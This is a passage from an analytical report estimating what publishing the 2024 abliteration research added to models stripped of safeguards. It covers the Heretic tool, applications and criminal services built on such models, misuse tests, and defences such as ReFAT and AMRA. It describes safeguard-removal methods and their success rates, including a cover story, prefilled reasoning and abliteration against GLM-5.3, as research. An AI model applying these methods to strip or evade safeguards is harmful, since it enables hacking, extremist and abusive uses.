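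*Uncensored AI in the Wild* includes a second monthly series, which grew most strongly in the second half of 2024. This timing is roughly consistent with hobbyists taking a few months to adopt a method published in April. However, Sokhansanj reports that jumps in the series tended to follow major source models, including Llama 2 in July 2023 and Mistral's release that autumn. Growth then slowed in 2025, when fewer notable source models came out. If new source models explain the jumps before the method was published and the slowdown afterward, they may also explain much of the rise in between.

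10a Labs' own data start in January 2024, so they include only three full months before the post, too few to estimate the earlier trend. Fitting a line to three points means estimating its height and slope, which leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the error. Suppose the monthly counts were 20, 30 and 25. The best-fitting line rises by 2.5 models a month, but the 95% confidence interval for that slope runs from about −53 to +58. A forecast one year ahead could therefore be anywhere from zero to several hundred models a month. Weekly counts would provide more points, but they would still cover only one winter.

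Counting models by the method used to make them gives a firmer upper limit than any of these trends. Lin and colleagues found 548 abliterated originals up to 1 July 2025, or about 39 a month in the 14 months after the post. If the research added models only through its own method, it added at most 548 originals. With roughly three compressed copies of each, the total is about 2,200 of the 11,598 models in the census. This limit would be somewhat too low if publicity about the post also encouraged people to fine-tune, or if many of the merged models contain abliterated ones. Even so, most of the models in Lin's data can't be a direct product of the 2024 research.

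### Comparing with models that publication affected less

A comparison group can deal with some of the problems that a trend can't. Difference-in-differences takes the change in a group affected by an event and subtracts the change in a similar group that wasn't affected. For stripped models, the obvious comparison group is ordinary modified versions of the same source models, such as those adapted for coding or another language, because a popular release like Llama 3 should increase the number of both.

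Suppose stripped versions rise from 100 to 180 a month after publication, while ordinary modified versions rise from 1,000 to 1,500. Because the groups differ so much in size, comparing ratios is better than subtracting counts. Stripped versions grew by a factor of 1.8 and the others by 1.5. Without publication, stripped versions would have grown by the same factor as the others, to 150 a month, so the effect of publication is 30 a month. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given 80.

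This works only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without publication, an assumption known as parallel trends. Hobbyists complained that the chat versions of Llama 3 were unusually restrictive, so its release probably increased demand for stripped versions more than demand for ordinary ones. The calculation would then count Llama 3's effect as an effect of publication. It would also overstate the effect of publication if hobbyists who read the post switched from making ordinary versions to making stripped ones, because the comparison group would shrink.

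Analysts can also compare source models with one another. The 2024 method should have made the most difference for models that few people would have bothered to fine-tune, and little or none for models on which it works badly. Microsoft's Phi family may belong to the second group. Its share of the stripped models in Sokhansanj's data fell from 3.5% before March 2025 to 1.4% afterward, and Sokhansanj suggests that its safeguards are harder to remove. But choosing Phi because it has few stripped versions would be circular, since the number of stripped versions is what the analyst is trying to explain. Analysts should instead group the families by testing how well the method works on each one, before anyone looks at the counts.

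The data for a comparison based on downloads already exist. *Economies of Open Intelligence* provides Hugging Face's weekly download history from June 2020 to August 2025, which the platform's own pages don't show. It covers 851,000 models and counts at most one download per user per day. An analyst could use it to compare downloads of stripped and ordinary versions for almost four years before the forum post and 16 months after it. The data leave out models with fewer than 200 total downloads, so they are better for studying how much models were used than how many were made. They also end before Heretic appeared.

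Repeating the calculation with placebo dates, on which nothing relevant happened, is a good check on any design. If the method finds a jump of 30% in April 2024 and jumps of 25% to 40% on several other dates, the April result is very weak evidence that publication had an effect. Sokhansanj's account of the waves after Llama 2 and Mistral suggests that some placebo dates in 2023 would produce large jumps.

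Lin's series is too short for this check to be conclusive. It covers 24 months, and requiring at least six months on each side of the dividing line leaves 13 possible dates, including the real one. Even if the real date gave the largest jump, the chance of that happening by luck would be one in 13, or about 8%.

### What Heretic added

The release of Heretic in November 2025 is easier to study because there are 22 months of data before it and the change was abrupt. Studying it shows the effect of a tool rather than of the 2024 paper, but it provides the best available evidence on substitution, which is how many people would have removed the safeguards from the same models by another method without Heretic.

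10a Labs reports about 89 new originals a month before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the 4.5 months after it. In the first quarter of 2026, the tool accounted for 54% of new originals. Applying that share to the monthly figure of 338 gives about 183 from Heretic and 155 from everything else. Each row below is based on a different assumption about what would have happened without the tool.

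| Without Heretic | Originals a month without it | Effect of the tool (ΔM) |
|---|---|---|
| Its users would have made the same models by other methods | 338 | 0 |
| Its users would have stripped models at the rate typical of older methods | 239 to 294 | 44 to 99 |
| Production would have kept growing along a straight line | 178 | 160 |
| Its users would have made nothing, and everyone else the same | 155 | 183 |
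| Production would have stayed at its earlier average | 89 | 249 |

The estimate in the first row is based on pure substitution. For it to be correct, production would have to have nearly quadrupled in the same winter for an unrelated reason, so it is useful as a lower limit but unlikely to be the answer.

The second row uses 10a Labs' figures for the average number of models each person produced. Heretic's users averaged 4.6, compared with 3.5 for people who edited models with an older programming library and 2.1 for those who fine-tuned on data without refusals. If every Heretic user would have stripped models anyway, but at one of these lower rates, then between 24% and 54% of the tool's output is additional, or 44 to 99 models a month. This estimate may be too high if the most productive people adopted Heretic first, or too low because Heretic's users had only a few months to reach their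 average.

The third row accounts for the substantial growth that an average of 89 a month over 22 months can hide. If production rose steadily from 20 in January 2024 to 158 in October 2025, the average would still be 89, but the trend would reach about 178 by January 2026. The starting figure of 20 is invented, and the 2025 slowdown reported by Sokhansanj suggests a flatter line. 10a Labs could settle how fast production grew by publishing its monthly counts.

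The last two rows differ by 66 a month because output from other methods rose from 89 to 155 between the two periods. The figure of 249 is right only if Heretic also caused this increase, perhaps by drawing attention to stripped models in general. But part of the increase probably happened before the tool could have had much influence. In November 2025, Heretic's 132 originals were 55.5% of the month's output, so other methods produced about 106, already more than 89.

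Output from other methods may not have risen at all. Across the whole dataset, 21% of originals show no sign of which method was used, and another 17% are identifiable as abliterated but not by which tool. If those shares also held after November and Heretic made all the models in both groups, its output was about 311 a month and that of other methods had fallen to 27. That would be strong evidence of substitution. The truth is probably somewhere between, but the published totals are consistent with either a rise or a collapse in other methods.

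The growth in the number of producers is just as ambiguous. 10a Labs credit Heretic with increasing the number from about 640 to more than 1,055, which is around 92 new producers a month, up from 29. But at 4.6 models each, the roughly 820 models attributed to Heretic would have come from about 180 people. Even if all 180 were new, more than half of the 415 new producers don't appear to have used Heretic. Many of them might have used it without saying so, but something else was probably attracting people at the same time.

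The 54% share covers January to early March 2026, but the monthly rate of 338 also includes November, when total output was only about 238. Later months must therefore have averaged roughly 365 to 385. Applying the 54% share gives about 200 a month from Heretic and 170 from other methods. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about substitution. The length of the later period is also slightly unclear, because two full months plus the 2.3 months that 10a Labs gives for 2026 make 4.3 months, not 4.5. Using 4.3 would raise the rate from 338 to about 352.

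Changes in market share, such as the recent majority for abliterated models that NPR reported, can't show whether abliteration adds to the total number of models with safeguards removed or just replaces fine-tuning. Suppose people used to make 80 fine-tuned models and 20 abliterated ones a month. Abliterated models would reach a 60% share if people kept making the 80 and added another 100 abliterated ones, which would double the total to 200. They would also reach 60% if people switched from fine-tuning to abliteration for 40 of the 80, which would leave the total at 100.

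Some producers also use both methods on the same model. In Sokhansanj's tests, several of the most compliant models combined abliteration with further fine-tuning, and 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned such a model. In these cases, the 2024 research improved fine-tuning instead of replacing it, and assigning each model to a single method hides this.

Together, the figures make an effect of either zero or 249 extra originals a month unlikely. An effect of 45 to 185 seems reasonable, and the lower half of that range is more likely if many of Heretic's users were already active.

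### How soon others would have found the method

Withholding *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* in April 2024 would have changed little if another team was about to publish the same result. The argument over novelty in the post's comments helps in judging how likely that was. In a section added in response, the researchers describe their way of finding the direction as a common technique. The post also calls the result on inducing refusals unsurprising and "implied by prior work". The remaining new steps are disabling refusal by erasing the direction and making the erasure permanent.

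Many people were doing closely related work, beyond the earlier steering papers. Zheng and colleagues had shown in 2024 that several open models separate harmful from harmless requests internally, and that system prompts shift a model's internal activity along a different direction, which affects how readily it refuses. They used this finding to make refusal more reliable. The post also mentions a then-recent Anthropic update suggesting that one direction controls "sleeper agent" behavior, in which a model acts differently when its input contains a hidden trigger. Nanda considered it standard wisdom at the time that models represent most concepts as single directions.

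One team seems to have made the essential discovery before the forum post. *Revisiting Jailbreaking for Large Language Models*, a preprint first listed in January 2024, reports that harmful requests set off particular patterns of activity inside a model, which it calls "safety patterns". Weakening these patterns made the model's safeguards much less effective and had a negligible effect on its other abilities. The paper also warns that the patterns are easy to extract and that people could misuse open models as a result. Researchers often revise preprints, so some results in the current text may date from after January. But if the main finding was in the January version, it was public more than three months before the forum post.

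According to the forum post, blocking the direction while a model runs is mathematically equivalent to editing the weights so that they never produce it. Somebody who had managed to block the direction could therefore have used some linear algebra to work out how to alter the model file permanently.

The near misses of 2023 suggest, by contrast, that the result might have taken longer to find without publication. Two capable groups, Rimsky and colleagues and Zou and colleagues, had most of what they needed and either missed the result or didn't publish it. One of Zou and colleagues' findings may even have discouraged people from trying. When a jailbreak stopped a model from refusing, their directions for harmfulness still identified the request as harmful, so the directions appeared not to control refusal.

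A very crude calculation gives a sense of the uncertainty. The January preprint was inspired by work that Zou and colleagues released in October 2023. Between then and the end of April 2024, two teams reported that weakening or erasing such a feature disables safeguards. Two discoveries in about seven months suggest an average wait of three and a half months between discoveries. With only two events, however, the 95% confidence interval for that average runs from about one month to 29 months. The calculation also assumes that the two teams were independent and that the rate was constant. In fact, the number of people studying the inside of language models was growing, which would shorten the wait.

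 On this evidence, another team would probably have published the full finding within a year, and quite possibly within a few months.

Hobbyists don't necessarily start using a finding when it is published, though. The January preprint doesn't appear to have started a trend in the more than three months it had to do so. Labonne's tutorial traces the method to the forum post, which had a short explanation, a memorable claim and a notebook that anyone could run. Another team might have published a dense paper with no code, and hobbyists might have taken another year to notice it. For stripped models, the relevant delay is therefore the wait for a usable version, which could be much longer than the wait for the finding itself.

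### Dividing the credit

Removing a model's safeguards with Heretic in 2026 required the 2024 finding, the tool and a source model worth editing. Suppose the three together led to 100 extra models a month, none of which would exist if any one of the three were missing. The effect of the finding is then 100 models a month, and so are the effects of the tool and the source model. Each figure is correct, because it measures what would change if that one thing were missing and everything else stayed the same. But the figures can't be added, since they would total 300 when there are only 100 models, and "the paper caused 100" doesn't mean that the tool caused none.

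The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides credit into shares that add up to the total. Each contribution's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the contributions could arrive. Suppose the forum post alone would have led to 40 models a month, the post and a tutorial together to 100, and the tutorial alone to none, because it would have had no finding to explain. If the post comes first, it adds 40 and the tutorial adds 60. If the tutorial comes first, it adds nothing and the post adds 100. Averaging the two orders gives the post 70 and the tutorial 30.

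The paper's Shapley value, its share of the responsibility, depends on which contributors are included. Hugging Face and cheap rented hardware were also necessary, and including them would reduce the paper's share without changing anything about the paper. A researcher deciding whether to publish needs to know what that decision would change, which Shapley values don't measure, though they may be a reasonable way to distribute praise or blame.

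What would have happened without each contribution depends on how easily it could have been replaced. Meta would have released Llama 3 regardless of what interpretability researchers did. If Labonne hadn't written a tutorial in June 2024, somebody else could have written one soon after, since another forum user had already applied the method in May. Heretic looks harder to replace, because nobody had built an equally popular tool in the previous 19 months. The finding itself falls between the tutorial and Heretic.

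When a contribution would have been replaced after a delay, its effect on the total number of models is roughly

ΔM ≈ r × d × (1 − s)

where r is the number of models a month that people make with the method, d is the delay in months, and s is the share they would have made by another method anyway. With Lin's figure of 39 abliterated originals a month, a delay of six months and half of the models substituted, ΔM is about 117 by July 2025. Delays of three and 12 months give about 59 and 234. Output was probably higher near the end of the period than at the start, which would raise these figures somewhat.

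The same reasoning gives a much less stable answer for 2026. If publishing the finding six months later had also delayed Heretic by six months, Heretic would not have existed by early March 2026. The decision to publish in April 2024 would then account for the tool's whole effect up to that date, which is as many as 1,120 originals at the highest estimate of 249 a month. If Heretic's developer would have built it in November 2025 anyway, the decision accounts for none of them. The second case seems more likely, because a finding published in late 2024 would still have been about a year old by November 2025. But the answer depends on one person's plans, which a regression on model counts can't reveal.

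### A range for each effect

The ranges below are for the decision to publish in April 2024, except in the Heretic row. The cost and quality figures come from the direct comparisons made in 2024. The release lag figures are judgments based on how quick fine-tuning had become by mid-2024.

| Effect | Range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Release lag, popular models | From no change to about three weeks sooner | Moderate |
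| Release lag, obscure models | From no change to many months sooner | Low, since nobody has measured it |
| Cost of stripping a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024 | $0 to $195 less, plus some hours or days of work on data | High for the money, low for the time |
| People able to strip a model | More, by an unknown number | Moderate for the direction only |
| Stripped originals by July 2025 | 0 to about 550 more, most likely 50 to 250 | Moderate for the upper limit, low for the likely range |
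| Stripped originals a month from Heretic, November 2025 to early March 2026 | 0 to 249 more, most likely 45 to 185 | Moderate that the effect is above zero, low for its size |
| Compliance of stripped models in 2024 | Within about 4 percentage points of fine-tuning | Moderate |
| Users | Probably more, with no defensible number | Low |

Confidence is low in several rows but could improve quickly. Monthly counts of originals by method, from early 2023 onward, would show whether fine-tuning slowed as abliteration grew, and 10a Labs and Lin et al. already hold most of the data. The delay before rediscovery will stay uncertain even with better counts.

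## Tracing use and harm downstream

People who run a stripped model at home usually leave no public trace. Developers who build software around these models are easier to follow because many publish their code on GitHub. Their applications partly show what people do with stripped models and which ones they choose.

### Applications built on stripped models

10a Labs searched GitHub for model names, typical phrases and topic tags, and found 44,705 candidates. It then used an AI classifier to narrow these to 1,643 applications that run on a model stripped of its safeguards, recommend one or select one by default. Numbers marked "about" in the table are calculated from percentages.

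| Type of application | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbots without refusals | About 610 | 37% |
| Document processing | About 260 | 16% |
| Cybersecurity tools | 257 | 16% |
| Sexual role-play | 76 | 5% |
| Sexual storytelling | 16 | 1% |
| Dedicated malware generators | 9 | 1% |
| Coding tools and other uses | About 415 | 25% |

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. That category covers tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware, but also tools for any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, which could include legal adult fiction. 10a Labs classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous. It had no category for harmless software, so even a program that summarizes documents counts as ambiguous if it uses a model with its safeguards removed.

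At least 53 of the 411 applications classified as malicious must be chatbots, document tools or something else, because the categories that sound dangerous (cybersecurity tools, malware generators and the two sexual categories) contain only 358 applications. The real number is probably higher, since some of the cybersecurity tools will be for testing systems with the owner's permission. Whether a general chatbot is malicious is a matter of judgment, and nobody checked the classifier's judgments by hand.

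It is also unclear how many people use these applications. Together they have about 11,600 GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks, for an average of seven each. Many are probably experiments that only their makers ran. But 110 mention the messaging service Telegram, where one bot can serve many people who have never installed a model. The search also missed private software, and GitHub's limit of 1,000 results per query cut off some searches in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

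New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The timing doesn't fit the 2024 research very well, since the rise accelerated only in mid-2025, more than a year after the forum post and months before Heretic. Ollama, the program that 10a Labs credits for the growth, appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, while only 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. Most application developers have little use for an uploaded model that no one has compressed or added to Ollama's catalog, so hundreds of extra uploads may lead to very few extra applications.

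AI coding assistants may also explain some of the increase, because they made small applications of any kind much quicker to write in 2025. A count of ordinary chatbot applications over the same months would help separate the two explanations. If their number also grew five- or sixfold, stripped models didn't become any more popular among developers.

### Which models the developers chose

Dolphin, a family of chat models dating from 2023, powers 499 of the applications, or 30%. Models from the leading producer of abliterated models power 109, or 7%. Dolphin's creator makes the Dolphin models mainly by fine-tuning open models on conversations without refusals, a method that predates the 2024 research. 10a Labs attributes Dolphin's lead mostly to its place in Ollama's catalog, which lets a developer add it with one command.

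Some malicious software depends little on abliteration. For example, one developer published a hacking assistant (201 stars) and a malware generator (25 stars) that both run on a version of Dolphin from December 2023, four months before the forum post. The developer didn't alter the model any further, and the malicious part is in the instructions and tools around it.

The two families overlap. A company that sells access to AI models commissioned a newer version of Dolphin, and its creator made it by combining fine-tuning with orthogonalization, another name for the weight edit used in abliteration. 10a Labs found 77 applications that use either this version or the company's own service. Counting all 77 as abliteration would raise its share from 7% to 11%.

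That is still a minimum, because about 1,035 applications, or 63%, use neither Dolphin nor the leading abliteration producer, assuming no application uses both. If all of them ran on abliterated models, abliteration's share would be about 70%. If they split in the same proportion as the two known groups, it would be 18%. This is close to abliteration's 19% share of uncompressed models in Lin and colleagues' census, although the two figures cover different periods and the match may be a coincidence.

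The 109 applications built on the leading abliteration producer's models have 4,264 stars, about 37% of the total and more than any other identifiable group. They average 39 stars each, against about five for the other applications. A few popular projects could account for most of these stars, and a star doesn't prove that anyone ran the software. But if stars are even a rough guide to use, abliteration's share of users is well above its share of applications.

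Neither share measures the effect of publication, because most developers who couldn't get an abliterated model could have chosen Dolphin, which was already free and easy to install. The most likely exceptions are developers who needed something Dolphin did poorly. 10a Labs find that the leading abliteration producer's models are mostly based on Chinese models and are especially popular in Chinese-language chat applications. Dolphin, which is based mainly on Western models, may have been a poor substitute for developers of those applications. If half of the developers using abliterated models would have switched to Dolphin, an 18% share for abliteration becomes a 9% effect on the number of applications. If nearly all of them would have switched, the effect is close to zero.

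### Paid services and underground forums

Lin and colleagues looked for commercial use in seven directories of AI tools. They found 188 web applications and linked 52 of them to models without safeguards. These services offer sexual role-play and storytelling, unrestricted chat, help with hacking, and malicious code. Some of the sexual role-play involves children. One service reportedly has more than 14,000 active users, many of whom pay $19.99 a month. If all of them paid, the service would take in about $280,000 a month.

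The researchers also found 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums. The main uses were again sexual role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members guided newcomers and shared scripts for building a cheap alternative to the malicious chatbots that criminals sell. Thirty-two listings are too few to estimate the size of the market, and a single seller may have many customers. But the listings show that some criminals deliberately look for models without safeguards, which the GitHub data can't show.

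Criminals were using models without safeguards before April 2024. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, first posted in January 2024, examined 212 malicious services and found that some ran on such models. Those services wrote phishing emails, built fake websites and generated code for attacks. Most of the 52 services in the later study probably did not rely on abliteration either, because abliterated models were a small minority in the same researchers' census.

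Newer services use abliteration more than older ones. The company that commissioned the Dolphin version also sells access to a model stripped of its safeguards with Heretic, alongside ordinary closed models. The startup that sells a stripped GLM-5.3 relies entirely on abliteration. SC Media, a trade publication, reports that the startup has not yet introduced robust identity checks. It also reports that some security firms value such a service for testing defenses, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves.

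### What models with safeguards will already do

An analyst estimating how much harm stripped models add also has to know how much help people can get from models with intact safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, put almost 2,500 requests for help with terrorism to 27 models and announced the results in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). About a third of the answers gave "usable uplift", meaning help beyond what a web search easily provides.

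That figure mostly describes ordinary models, since only two of the 27 were stripped of their safeguards. If every model received about the same number of requests, those two produced 7% of the answers. Even if all of their answers gave usable uplift, the other 25 models would still have given it about 28% of the time. The four models ranked lowest for safety were the two stripped models and two from the French developer Mistral that still had their safeguards.

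The two stripped models complied with nearly every request, but how much stripping contributed to that depends on the comparison. Across the whole test, models complied 17% of the time when a request stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when the same request claimed to be for research. A person who is willing to lie therefore gains less from a stripped model than one who isn't. The test also allowed only one attempt at each question. Tech Against Terrorism describes its results as a conservative minimum partly for this reason, and that is right for the overall risk. But the one-attempt limit probably exaggerates the advantage of stripped models, because rephrasing a question several times will get more out of an ordinary model, while a model that already complies with nearly every request has little room to improve.

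Refusal rates also varied by subject, at about 80% for requests about explosives but only about a third for those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms. Removing safeguards makes little difference where a model rarely refuses, so the effect should be largest for the subjects that developers protected most carefully. The pilot included only two models with safeguards removed, too few to show which subjects those are. It also covered only 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse, all in English.

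### The web-search objection

People have argued for years that a model adds nothing by repeating dangerous information that is already online. If they are right, harm could stay the same even if the number of users rose greatly. Critics of this argument usually reply that a model can also combine sources, fill gaps, correct mistakes and encourage a person who is wavering, and that small amounts of help can add up over a long exchange.

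Tech Against Terrorism tried to test the objection. For each request, software ran the equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person could find in a comparable time. Testers then graded how much the model's answer added to those results and, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, checked its accuracy. For those weapons and explosives, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public sources. Nine gave accurate, usable instructions.

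This is better than assuming an answer either way, and it counts against the strongest version of the objection. But "at least one answer" is a low bar for a model that gave around 90, and the results depend on the quality of the automated search. A patient person with access to a library or a specialist forum might have found more. The test also did not measure whether people who had the answers were any more able to carry out an attack. Measuring that would require a study comparing people with and without a model on safe substitute tasks.

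Web search is also the wrong baseline for measuring the effect of the 2024 research. An abliterated model might offer far more help than a search engine but barely more than a fine-tuned copy of the same source model. The pilot can't separate these effects because it had no fine-tuned version to compare with the two stripped models.

### What abliteration added to GLM-5.3

The September 2026 study by Fasano and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of abliteration, because Anthropic's researchers tested several ways around the safeguards of one model, GLM-5.3. The model refused when they asked it directly to attack a critical system in a simulation, and they then tried each alternative 50 times. According to Vonk, a cover story about a security exercise worked in 64% of attempts, writing the start of the model's reasoning for it worked in 92%, and abliteration worked in all of them.

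Compared with the direct request, abliteration accounted for all of the attacker's success. It added 36 percentage points over the cover story but only eight over the second trick, which failed in four of 50 attempts while abliteration failed in none. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time. The second trick requires control over how the model runs, which everyone with the weights has. In this test, then, publishing the weights accounted for most of the attacker's access, and abliteration made it slightly more reliable.

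A model's reliable compliance may matter more to attackers in real use than in the test. An attacker who leaves a model to work alone for hours doesn't want to deceive it again whenever it hesitates, and removing its safeguards makes that unnecessary. For a model this large, Anthropic's edit took about 2,200 GPU-hours, or $4,400, and its researchers estimate that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. A criminal group could pay that, but few hobbyists would. The study did not include a fine-tuned version, so it doesn't measure what a criminal group would have lost without the 2024 finding.

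The hacking ability itself came from the source model. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release publicly. Vonk points out that Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in closed models. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks, about four months behind the best American models.

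Some misuse of open models doesn't require removing their safeguards. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it found that the safeguards as released allowed the model to help develop software exploits. An analyst who attributes every attack involving an open model to the removal of safeguards will therefore overstate the effect of removing them.

### From tests to recorded harm

Tests show what a model would do if asked, but not how people have used it. The best-known count of actual incidents is Tech Against Terrorism's tracker, which by July 2026 listed more than 30 public cases in which people had used AI as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. That link doesn't establish that AI caused the deaths, since an attacker who asked a chatbot a few questions might have killed the same number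 of people without it.

The totals cover AI in general and don't show how many cases involved a stripped model. At least some attackers have used ordinary services. SOFX's *Eight of ten AI chatbots assisted teen users planning violent attacks* mentions Finnish court records in which a 16-year-old had used ChatGPT to research a stabbing. ChatGPT is a closed service, so nobody had edited its weights. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) likewise covers attempts to use Anthropic's own closed models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. People whom a company blocks may move to a stripped model, but a count of blocked attempts can't show how many do.

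Closed services are also more likely to appear in such records, because the company can log conversations and report dangerous ones to the police. Someone who runs a stripped model at home leaves evidence only on that computer, which investigators may never examine. A lack of known cases would therefore be weak evidence that stripped models do no harm.

A simple product shows what it takes to get from a total like the tracker's to the effect of publication:

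ΔH ≈ H × a × b × c

H is harm in which AI played a part, *a* is the share of it that involved a stripped model, *b* is the share of those cases in which someone had stripped the model by abliteration, and *c* is the share of the abliteration cases that would not have happened without publication. Suppose that H is 30 cases. If *a* is 20%, *b* is 50% and *c* is 10%, publication accounts for 0.3 cases. If they are 50%, 80% and 50%, it accounts for six. These percentages are invented, but the public record rules out neither set. The application data offer a rough guide to *b*, but people who plan attacks may not choose the same models as people who build chatbots.

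*c* also depends on when the harm occurs. If another team would have published a usable version of the method within about a year, *c* for harm in 2026 is close to zero, unless the earlier publication also made Heretic or the companies that now sell stripped models appear sooner. Harm in the second half of 2024 is the most likely to have depended on publication, but the models available to strip then were much less capable.

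For cyberattacks, another way to look for an effect is to watch what happens after a dangerous open model is released. A little over a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, saw little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of serious software vulnerabilities and reported hacks followed. At the end of October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his earlier view but was "nervous about it". He expects open models to accelerate existing trouble more than to create a new kind. He also notes that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page.

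Even a clear rise in attacks that autumn would not show that stripped models were responsible. Closed models had also become much better at finding flaws, and attackers could have used a cover story to get help from GLM-5.3 with its safeguards in place. Separating these causes requires evidence from individual cases. When investigators recover a model from a suspect's computer, they could record which model it was derived from and whether and how it was stripped. The tracker could also publish its cases by type of tool. Even 30 cases sorted this way would make it possible to estimate *a* and *b* from evidence, although *c* would still depend on what each attacker would have used instead.

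## Measuring what defenders gained

Publication can help defenders as well as attackers, and the same counterfactual test applies to both. For a benefit B, such as a working defence, the gain is ΔB = B₁ − B₀, where B₁ is what defenders had after the April 2024 publication and B₀ is what they would have had without it. The number of later papers that use the finding doesn't measure ΔB, because some of the researchers who wrote them would have reached similar results another way.

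Like the harm, this gain depends on how much sooner publication made the finding available. The first defence described below appeared in September 2024, five months after the forum post. If another team had published the finding six months later, and the defence had again taken five months, it would have appeared around March 2025. In that case, publication brought the defence forward by six months, which helped only if a developer used it during that time.

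Some of the benefit to defenders only offsets harm that the published research made possible. If nobody knew about abliteration, nobody would need a defence against it. Such a defence therefore counts as a separate gain only to the extent that it also stops attacks that would have existed anyway, such as jailbreak prompts.

### Training a model to refuse without the direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests while intermittently erasing the refusal direction, a method they call ReFAT. The model then has to learn to recognise harmful requests by other signs. The direction shifts as the weights change, so the researchers recalculated it every few steps.

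They tested it on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared it with several kinds of safety training that don't use the refusal direction. This makes the paper unusually useful for estimating B₀. The table shows how often attacks got harmful answers. The figures for jailbreak prompts are averages over four attacks, calculated from the published results.

| Model and attack | No added training | Best alternative to ReFAT | ReFAT |
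|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, jailbreak prompts | 16.6% | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, direction erased | 53.3% | 36.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B, jailbreak prompts | 70.9% | 27.0% | 18.4% |
| Mistral-7B, direction erased | 85.6% | 44.6% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B, jailbreak prompts | 34.8% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Gemma-7B, direction erased | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The best alternative achieved 83% to 89% of ReFAT's improvement against jailbreak prompts, but only 39% to 66% of its improvement against erasure. The finding therefore helped defenders most against erasure, the attack it had made popular.

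ReFAT's clearer advantage is that it needs less computation. Each training step takes 1.5 forward passes through the model and one backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. Two of the alternatives take 11 forward and 11 backward passes. A developer without enough computing power for those methods might be able to use ReFAT.

Ordinary performance changed little in these tests. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by less than one percentage point. Mistral answered 88.4% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, down from 92.4%, and the other two models' rates hardly changed. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports a harder trade-off for a related method that also erases the direction at random during training. Erasing it too rarely leaves the model vulnerable, and erasing it too often makes the model refuse harmless requests.

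### Longer refusals and a disguised signal

Chat models tend to refuse in a short, standard sentence. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this pattern concentrates refusal in a signal that is easy to find and erase. They trained three small models on longer refusals that describe the topic neutrally, decline to help and then explain why.

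| Model | Refusals after abliteration, original | Refusals after abliteration, trained on longer refusals | MMLU before any attack, original and trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 47.5%, 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.6%, 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 60.9%, 59.6% |

All six models had refused at least 93% of the harmful requests before abliteration. Abliteration also did more damage to the defended models, so an attacker would get a somewhat worse model. The MMLU scores of the defended Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B fell by about five points, compared with about one point for the undefended versions.

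These results probably overstate the protection. A language model judged whether each answer was safe, and it could mistake a vague description of the topic for a refusal even if the attacked model no longer declined to help. The attack was the standard one from 2024. The performance tests wouldn't show whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests.

The idea of longer refusals also had another source. In 2024, Qi and colleagues showed that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a response, and they proposed training that also affects later words. Somebody could have got the idea from that work without knowing about the refusal direction.

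Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, instead tried to disguise the refusal signal. The method, AMRA, edits the parts of the model that produce the signal so that they produce a random substitute, or alias, and then adjusts later parts to respond to the alias as they did to the original. An attacker who compares harmful and harmless requests should then have trouble finding the direction to erase.

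Truong reports the results for AMRA as a refusal score, on which higher numbers mean a stronger tendency to refuse. Abliteration lowered the score of undefended Llama-3-8B from 10.0 to 5.7, and that of the defended version from 10.2 to 7.8. On Gemma-2-9B the score fell from 7.1 to −16.0 without the defence and from 7.2 to −1.3 with it. The defence clearly helped, but the published results don't include refusal rates after the attack, so we can't tell how many harmful requests the attacked models would answer, with or without the defence.

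The defence reduced some models' performance much more than others'. Llama's score on a mathematics test fell by 1.4 percentage points, while Gemma's fell by 22.6 points, from 56.2% to 33.6%, which few developers would accept. The defence is also useless once a model's original weights are public, because anyone can abliterate those instead.

### What stronger attacks did

Tests by other researchers were much less favourable to ReFAT. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) compared several defences on Llama-3-8B, including their own, which adds a strong false signal so that the attacker erases the wrong direction. They tested the defences against standard erasure, Heretic, and a repeated attack that erases a direction, then finds and erases what remains, for up to eight rounds.

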